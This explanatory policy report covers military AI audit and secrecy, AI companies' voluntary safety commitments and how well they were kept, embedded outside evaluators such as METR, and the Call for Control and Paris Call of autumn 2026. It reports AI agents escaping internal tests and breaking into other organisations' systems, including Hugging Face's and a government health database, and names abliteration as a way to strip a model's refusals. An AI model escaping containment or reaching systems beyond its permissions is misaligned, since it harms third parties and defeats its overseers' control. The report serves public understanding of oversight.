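The obvious objection to all these texts is that military secrecy prevents outside review. No defence ministry will publish the source code of a targeting system, and journalists, courts and foreign governments can't judge a system they aren't allowed to examine. Most of the texts accept this by limiting review to a state's own personnel. But internal auditors may be reluctant to embarrass their superiors, especially if the system has killed civilians by mistake.

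But an army has strong reasons of its own to find faults. If the truck software can't tell a truck from a tractor, the army wastes ammunition and may endanger its own convoys. Internal auditors can deal with such faults well if they have enough staff, authority and access to the supplier's data. Internal audit works less well when the fault suits the institution, for example if commanders prefer a system that marks too many targets to one that misses some.

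Independent government bodies can also review the military's use of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for the US Congress. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* examined how the Pentagon was carrying out its guidance on responsible AI, which is based on the 2020 principles. By February the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI. Its guidance set out 64 lines of work and left much of that work to individual services and agencies.

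GAO surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidance. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with it, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

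Ten officials can't represent 378 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation to address the shortage, but GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the empty posts. This supports part of the objection, because a commitment to self-review means little without reviewers. It also shows the value of an outside body with access, since the public would probably not have learned about the three filled posts from the Pentagon.

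The practical alternative to inspection between states is confidence-building, which means sharing enough information to make dangerous misunderstandings less likely. The Pathways suggest that governments exchange their policies and their methods for legal reviews, hold joint exercises, visit one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. If a software fault sends a drone across a border, a telephone line could let one government explain the fault before the other retaliates.

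These measures don't prove that anyone is telling the truth, since a state could share an excellent policy on human control and ignore it in battle. The measures help most when neither side wants a war and both fear an accident. They would help more if the two largest military powers took part.

### When disclosure helps an attacker

Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose. If the army published its test results, an enemy would learn that the truck software misses vehicles under netting and would use more of it. A saboteur could use a list of data sources to choose which websites to poison, and a detailed report of how someone got round a model's safeguards could serve as instructions for doing it again. An attacker who has a model's weights can use private computers to try thousands of ways to fool the model, without alerting anyone.

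Withholding the information also has drawbacks. Other customers of the same supplier may be running the same faulty model, and they can't protect themselves from a weakness they haven't heard about. Companies that find flaws in ordinary software often tell the maker privately and publish the details once a fix is available. This is harder with a learned model, because retraining may not remove the fault and may introduce new ones.

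Defence texts deal with the conflict mainly by limiting who can see the information. The Political Declaration provides for a state's own defence personnel to examine a system's data and documentation, but does not require access for anyone else. The Pathways ask states to share methods and policies, which reveal less than test results do, and only "where consistent with national security". NATO's 2021 strategy includes security audits that "stress-test" systems against interference and sabotage, so that friendly experts find weaknesses before attackers do. In the June memorandum, Trump told officials to submit test methods "at appropriate classification levels" and to publish them only where appropriate. He also offered companies joint exercises and threat intelligence.

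Audit trails also create a security problem. A complete record of the truck software would list its data sources, failed tests and known weaknesses, which is information an enemy would want to steal. The Pathways call for protecting data confidentiality in one paragraph and for audit trails in the next, but offer no advice on what to do when the two conflict.

That leaves the decision with the institution that holds the information, which may mistake a threat to its reputation for a threat to national security. None of these texts gives outsiders a way to challenge a claim that something is too sensitive to release. Yet much information about oversight can be released with little risk. For example, the number of filled posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI division was useful to Congress and would not help anyone evade detection.

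## What have AI companies promised to disclose, and have they done it?

Few governments have auditors who can inspect records on frontier models the way Congress's auditors can inspect the Pentagon's, because the companies hold the training data, test results and incident reports. Since 2023 the White House, the G7 and the hosts of the Seoul summit have each asked companies to disclose more of this information voluntarily.

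### The Hiroshima principles and code

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October they published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a voluntary code of conduct containing eleven matching actions. The *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), explains that the principles contain the basic considerations and the code adds detail on how to apply them.

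| Subject | What developers should do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Combine internal tests with independent external ones, before and after release | Choice of methods left open |
| Traceability | Keep track of datasets, processes and decisions during development | "should seek to enable" |
| Public reporting | Publish a transparency report on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Only for "new significant releases" |
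| Incident sharing | Share evaluation reports, safety risks and attempts to get round safeguards with other developers, governments and researchers | "as appropriate" |
| Technical standards | Help to develop international standards and use them | Use "where appropriate" |

The G7's traceability clause repeats the OECD's phrase about datasets, processes and decisions, but specifies decisions "made during system development". This settles an ambiguity in the OECD text, because the decisions must be choices people made while building the model, such as which data to leave out, and not a model's refusal of a loan. It also narrows the clause, since a developer could document its training perfectly, delete every log of what the model later did for customers, and still comply. After release, the G7 only encourages organisations to keep documentation of reported incidents.

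The G7 also differs from China on labelling. Under the principles, the hidden data attached to AI-generated content should identify the service or model that made it, but "need not include user information". An investigator could trace a fake picture to an app without learning who asked for it.

Small firms have struggled to apply some of the principles. At a G7 workshop in July 2025, participants often named those on testing, monitoring after release and technical standards as the hardest, and many said they lacked the expertise.

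### Who reports to the OECD?

Companies didn't sign the Hiroshima code, so in 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to design another way to find out who was following it. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a public questionnaire built around the code's eleven actions, opened in February 2025. According to CADE Project's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the first version covered risk identification, information security, transparency, governance, content authentication, safety research and the advancement of human interests.

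Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses advanced AI may answer the questions. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with different questions for companies that build models, build applications or only use AI, and updated the questions to take account of AI agents.

The OECD publishes the answers in full and warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" them. An organisation that reports may appear under the Hiroshima brand on the OECD's website, but this doesn't certify that the organisation follows the code.

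The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, as it announced in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The 2025 total reached 25, and the new round had added 35 by the end of November 2026. Many organisations reported in both years, so fewer than 50 have taken part in total.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have not reported. Mistral, the leading French developer, was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to use the new version, but it had not submitted a report six months later. The organisations that did report include the operator of the Paris metro and a Korean preparatory school, whose reports contain nothing about the most dangerous models.

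In September 2025 the OECD analysed the first reports and found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). The analysis relied on unverified answers, so it is better evidence of what companies say than of what they do. The reports are still useful because customers can compare two suppliers' answers to the same question, and journalists can quote an answer they find to be false.

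### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023, before the G7 finished its code, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders test their models, to share information about risks, to protect model weights from theft and to publish reports on what their models could do. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. Nobody formally withdrew them after President Biden's order on AI was rescinded, but they are now mainly of historical interest.

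Sixteen companies made the more ambitious Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Samsung and China's Zhipu among them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records the companies that joined later, which brought the total to 20.

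Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy explaining how it would identify and control severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

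Suppose a new model reaches a developer's threshold for biological weapons risk, so the developer adds a filter to block dangerous questions. The developer has promised not to release the model if testers keep getting past the filter and no other measure works. No government made as definite a promise at Bletchley or Seoul.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, which weakens the commitments. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition, although they had promised to take advice from governments and other outsiders. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models and both keep their word. A company can also revise a threshold when one of its models gets close to it.

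### Did the companies keep their word?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check on the American promises. The researchers used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no questions, and looked for proof in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers before the team settled the rest.

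The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the individual scores.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with its AI safety institute.

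A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, since some were probably doing these things already.

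The easiest Seoul promise to check is the publication of a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung, which Stelling and colleagues don't list among the companies with a framework or those without one.

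Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards can't fully explain the low scores.

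The frameworks were often vaguest on the points that mattered most for the Seoul promise. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and seven gave internal auditors no role.

xAI shows how much room this leaves. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. By then the company had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI had also promised in its framework to share evaluation results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

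These scores measure documents, so a careless company that writes well can outscore a careful one that writes little. They also measure whether a framework includes a process, not how good the process is. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

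Compliance would be easier to judge if companies worded their promises more precisely. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests translating the promises into controls, which are specific procedures that a reviewer can check. For example, a promise to "test models regularly for dangerous capabilities" is open to interpretation. If the rule were instead that a named manager must sign the results of a biological weapons test before every release, a reviewer would only have to ask for the signatures.

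### What do the transparency scores measure?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies tell the public about their models, regardless of what they had promised. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to policies for reporting misuse. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This is still the latest edition of the index, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about training, reused its indicators in October 2026.

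Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about their tests, but seldom enough for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If a model was trained on the test questions, its score may be a poor measure of what it can do.

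The average had been 58 a year earlier, but this drop exaggerates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers updated the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. They also added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek. Information that a company has stopped publishing is clearer evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the most open companies.

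A high transparency score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is safe, because a developer could gain points by admitting that it had hardly tested a model for dangerous capabilities. IBM's score shows that companies can disclose far more than most do, but IBM mainly sells to other businesses, which may demand more information than the users of a free chatbot. IBM may also have fewer secrets that its rivals want.

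What companies disclose at release also goes out of date, because they keep changing their models. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on what they disclose about such changes. The average was 44 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 62 per cent and Meta lowest. Undisclosed changes weaken traceability. If the bank in the loan example rents its model and the supplier changes it without notice, the bank's log may show the same version on two days when customers dealt with different models.

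The broadest recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June, including public documents and survey answers. The index has 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing.

| Company | White House promises, 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety Index, overall, 2026 | Safety Index, information sharing, 2026 |
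|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | 20% | C | B- |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | None published | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign at Seoul | D- | D |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign at Seoul | F | D- |
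| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F | D- |

The sources for the table are Wang and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic's scores of 80 per cent and 34 per cent are compatible because the researchers used different criteria. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step toward a loosely worded promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues compared the company's policy with standards from industries that have had decades to develop them. The order of the companies is more informative than any single score. The same three or four companies score highest each time, and all three leaders got their best grade in the Safety Index for sharing information. The panel judged them better at describing their risks than at controlling them.

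That judgment is partly subjective. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns for stricter regulation, and some members of the panel have publicly warned about advanced AI for years. The grades are useful as informed opinion, but they are not measurements like a count of published frameworks.

The index's most serious finding, based on public company policies, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

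The companies argue that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the world may get the dangerous model anyway. But if a pledge lapses whenever a competitor goes ahead, the least careful competitor determines whether it holds. Such a pledge is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which companies made about their own models. The passages quoted above contain no exception for what rivals do. Still, because each company controls its own thresholds, an outsider would struggle to prove that any of them had broken that promise.

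### Assessors inside the companies

All of these studies rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators ongoing access to frontier companies, much as bank supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.

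The following month, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team received company equipment and a place to work. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that the team's access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

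This is a large change from METR's earlier work. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR relied on documents and conversations. It read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report, saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic decided what to hand over, so METR could only ask about things it already suspected. An evaluator working on site with access to the company's systems can find problems that nobody thought to mention.

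In a broader arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), limits each to an agreed scope.

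| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | METR, with six staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

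Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

The French journalist Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic would not be able to veto the evaluators' findings. The first report from the new arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster.

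METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions. It disclosed that they affected important evidence, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was complete. But outsiders still can't judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

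### Do companies still mark their own work?

Before the first assessors arrived at Anthropic, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they could not do the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to refuse an audit. SE Gyges also thought METR had too few people, and pointed out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

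The criticism of METR's independence is reasonable, but METR's November report is some evidence against the harshest version of it. An organisation that wanted to protect Anthropic could have said less about the redactions. Anthropic's stated criteria also require that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Friendships are harder to rule out, since few people can assess a frontier model and many of them have worked together. Using several assessors, as OpenAI plans to, reduces the risk that one team's loyalties will decide the result.

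Staffing is a practical problem, because six people can't follow everything in a company that trains and releases models throughout the year. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face has an interest here, since it is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but she is right about repeatable tests, because a finding is more credible when a second team can reproduce it.

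The point about authority is the strongest. A bank supervisor works for the state and can demand changes, and the bank can't ask her to leave. METR can publish a warning, but it can't delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The main consequence of a bad finding for Anthropic is bad publicity.

Embedded assessors therefore partly answer the objection that companies assess their own work. Someone else now examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion, which neither the OECD questionnaire nor the published frameworks provide. But the company still chooses the assessor and decides how much of the evidence the public sees and what happens if the result is bad. The arrangements also cover companies that already led the rankings. Nothing similar has been announced for xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek, which received the three failing grades.

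Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed on-site inspectors as a first step, but his statement *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) calls for "independent, binding oversight" by governments. Disclosure laws in California and the EU already refer to the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic redacted evidence because it might help competing developers. A government inspector that builds no models could read that evidence in confidence and tell the public whether it supports METR's conclusions.

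## What did the declarations of autumn 2026 add?

Between September and December 2026, governments, companies and a British foundation issued four texts on AI. Two of them, the Call for Control and the Paris Call, returned to the severe risks that had disappeared from the summit declarations of Paris and New Delhi. They also included ideas that were not in the summit texts, such as an international body that could call states together when models reach a dangerous level of ability.

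### What prompted the new texts?

Governments had treated loss of control over AI as a possibility in the summit texts, but by September 2026 they had actual cases to discuss. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several from the preceding months. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

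On 23 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed another case, in which an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports the disclosure. It also reports that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate, whereas only five delegations had done so four years earlier.

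Developers also issued warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build advanced systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

Some people suspect that such warnings are marketing, because a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, acknowledged this suspicion but said that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. The incidents are better evidence than the warnings, because the victim of a break-in can check its own records.

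### The Call for Control

The Call for Control is about a page long and contains three requests. The leaders addressed the first to companies, the second to governments and regional organisations, and the third to the members of the United Nations.

The leaders want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They say qualified evaluators should have "sufficient access to assess risks". This is more useful than the Seoul ministers' phrase "promoting credible external evaluations" because it ties access to a purpose. An evaluator could argue that access to a chat window isn't sufficient, since the team that had only that failed in the experiment with hidden objectives. But the leaders didn't specify who decides what is sufficient, and if the company decides, the evaluator can only object.

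The testing before release that the leaders ask for also wouldn't have prevented the July break-in, because the agents escaped during a test. Preventing such incidents requires secure test environments and close supervision of models that only the company's own staff use. "Safety protocols" could cover both, but the leaders didn't mention either.

The second request is for governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's records in Kenya through a flaw in widely used software. If the Kenyan government tells the others within a day, hospitals in Finland can fix the same flaw before anyone exploits it there. The leaders left details open, including what counts as serious, how quickly to report and who receives the reports. They also want countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted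 evaluation. The UN panel had found in July that most countries lack these.

The third request is the most ambitious, though its verb is weak. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" with three functions:

- It would set standards, for example for what an adequate test of a model's hacking ability involves.
- It would "enable verification", which could mean sending inspectors or only supplying methods that national inspectors use.
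- It would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to attack a power grid without human help.

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them. An international institution could set one threshold for everybody, which a company couldn't quietly change as its model approached it. But the power to convene states is modest, because a meeting doesn't stop anyone from training or releasing a model. The institution would also have to find out that a model had crossed the threshold, probably from the developer's tests or an independent evaluator, so the third request depends heavily on the first.

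Twenty-two people signed the appeal at its launch. The list published by Finland's president has 21 leaders from 20 countries, since both the Finnish president and the prime minister signed, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. News reports that gave the number of countries as 21 may have counted Finland twice. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. The appeal remains open to leaders of other countries, but none appears to have joined since.

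The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, as Stanciuc pointed out the next day. The leaders were therefore asking for mandatory testing mainly from companies based outside their own countries. They have some influence over those companies because the EU and the other signatories are large markets, but they can't inspect an office in San Francisco.

Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the proposed institution but called on governments to go further and press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had already urged limits on it until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also opposed any "liability shield", a law that protects AI companies from being sued for the harm they cause.

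Brakel's most practical suggestion was for governments to invest in hardware verification, technology for checking what computer chips are being used for. The leaders hadn't explained how the new institution would verify anything. If inspectors could confirm from the chips themselves that nobody was training a forbidden model, the United States and China could make an agreement without having to trust each other. But Brakel presented the technology as still needing investment, so an institution created next year couldn't rely on it.

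### The Security Council and the G7

Two days after the launch, the UN Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council has 15 members and, unlike the General Assembly, can adopt decisions that bind every UN member. France, which held the presidency that month, convened the meeting. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibility for international security.

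Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the members. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) records what three of them asked for.

| Speaker | Incidents | Standards and verification |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
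| Sam Altman | Fast, accurate reporting and classification, with secure channels for sharing threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Dario Amodei | | Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments |

Bengio also called for licensing, which would require developers to get permission before building or releasing a frontier model. Amodei wanted states to begin with narrow agreements that all of them could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. His approach has a better chance of early success because no government publicly defends that use. Such a ban would do little about AI agents that break into computer systems, since nobody ordered them to.

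Bengio disputed the companies' explanation that competition prevents them from slowing down. Stanciuc quotes him telling the ambassadors that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose to. Altman partly agreed, telling the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that governments accountable to their people should shape those decisions.

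The governments disagreed about who should make the rules. Xinhua's Chinese-language report summarises their speeches. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot urged states to write rules together within the UN and build a global system of AI governance. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI but thought each state should decide on its own controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security.

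Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress was no reason to pause. He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reports. His objection is about authority more than risk, since a government can take the break-ins seriously and still refuse to let an international body set its rules. As one of the Council's five permanent members, the United States can veto its resolutions, so the Council can't adopt binding rules on frontier AI while the US government holds this position.

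The Center also describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Incident reporting is the most likely subject for wider agreement, because the two governments have already accepted some cooperation on it and both Bengio and Altman asked for more.

The Paris Call later credited the Security Council meeting with helping to lay the groundwork for it. It gave similar credit to "the G7 Evian AI meeting", held under France's G7 presidency, but didn't describe what that meeting had agreed. It also cited the G7's Hiroshima code of 2023, which is still the group's more concrete contribution.

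### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The governments and companies that met in Paris on 9 November went into more detail than the leaders had in September. They named the risks of misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the dangers from models that become more autonomous or don't behave as intended, "including loss of control". France had left all of this out of the Paris Statement 21 months earlier.

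The strength of the promises varies a great deal. The table is based on the text published by Government.nl.

| Provision | Who acts | Main verb | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | Policy makers, researchers and developers | "are committed to establishing" | Commitment, with no date |
| Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format | All | "agree to publish" | Commitment, for "non-sensitive" findings only |
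| Compliance with national safety standards, with third-party evaluation | All | "commit to ensure" | Commitment |
| Disclosing capabilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | "commit to disclose" | Commitment |
| Supporting independent evaluation of their models | Frontier developers | "support" | Commitment with several qualifiers |
| Mechanisms to shut models down | Frontier developers | "commit to implement" | Commitment, for operations "within their control" |
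| Removal of safeguards from models | Frontier developers | "acknowledge" | Recognition |
| Continuous risk management and monitoring | Frontier developers | "recognize the importance" | Recognition |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Recognition |
| Incident classification and reporting | All | "recognize the value" | Recognition |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Commitment |

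The common framework would include technical standards, evaluation tools and methods that keep up with the models. The signatories want it to build on existing frameworks and on the international network of institutes that test AI. They did not name anyone to write it. They also committed "researchers" to the task, although no research institution signed.

The promise to publish findings is more concrete. At present, one developer may report that its model succeeded in 12 per cent of simulated break-ins, and another that its model showed "limited" hacking ability. With a standard format, both would have to report the same kind of figure, along with how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use. The signatories also plan a public repository, which "could encompass" testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. A university in Sierra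 Leone could then repeat an existing test without designing its own.

Limiting the repository to "non-sensitive" results could remove much of its value. Some results need protection, such as the exact prompts that made a model explain how to culture a pathogen. But companies may also hold back findings that could help competitors, as Anthropic did with METR's November report. If companies treat commercially awkward findings as sensitive, the repository will mostly contain tests that models passed.

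### Two promises on independent evaluation

The general clause, which has no exceptions, commits all signatories to strict compliance with safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A few lines later, frontier developers promise only to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate and consistent with their existing practices.

A company refusing an evaluator would cite the second version, and a government insisting on one would cite the first. Lawyers often assume that a specific clause takes priority over a general one, which favours the company. No court can settle the meaning of a declaration, so the question will matter only if a signatory government presses it.

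Another weakness of the general clause is that it relies on standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, so a country with no standards for frontier models gives companies nothing to comply with. The text also leaves unclear which country's authorities are competent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have their headquarters in the United States, which didn't sign. If the home country's authorities are competent, the three companies answer to a government outside the agreement. If the authorities of each country where people use the model are competent, the companies may face nine sets of standards, which would be a good reason to finish the common framework quickly.

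### Shutdown, incidents and whistleblowers

The shutdown clause deals with the gap in the September appeal. Frontier developers commit to mechanisms that can stop a model's operations "including during training and internal use". If such a mechanism had been working in July, OpenAI could have used it on agents that were still inside a company test. It would have helped only if somebody had noticed the problem in time. Real-time monitoring would make this likely, but the signatories merely recognised its importance. They also didn't specify when a developer should use the mechanism.

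The phrase "within their control" excludes models that other people have already downloaded, which developers can't take back. This is a large exception for Mistral, Black Forest Labs and other signatories that release open weights. Developers acknowledge the related risk of abliteration, a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address this risk while keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation, but nobody has promised a method for doing so.

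On incidents, the signatories declare themselves committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the details that follow are much weaker. They only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones. A reporting system needs an agreed classification. Without one, one company might record an agent's escape as a cyberattack, a second as a failed test and a third as a software bug, and a regulator who asked all three for their "AI control incidents" might receive only one report. The signatories did use that term, and they included warning signs that appear before any serious harm. Both are steps toward the common definition Bengio had asked for.

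The whistleblower clause is one of the firmest. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for employees and others to raise concerns about systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. The person needs only "reasonable grounds", so an engineer who reports a danger in good faith but turns out to be wrong should still be protected. A government can keep this promise without waiting for any company. But an engineer in OpenAI's San Francisco office would be reporting to a foreign government, which can't stop her employer from dismissing her under American law.

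Governments also recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Their stated reasons were to protect the people affected and to give companies "legal certainty". These aims may conflict. A law that made developers pay for all the damage their models cause would provide certainty, but so would a law that capped their payments at a low figure. Such a cap would come close to the liability shield that Brakel had warned against in September, and the Paris text doesn't rule it out.

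### Who signed in Paris, and who didn't?

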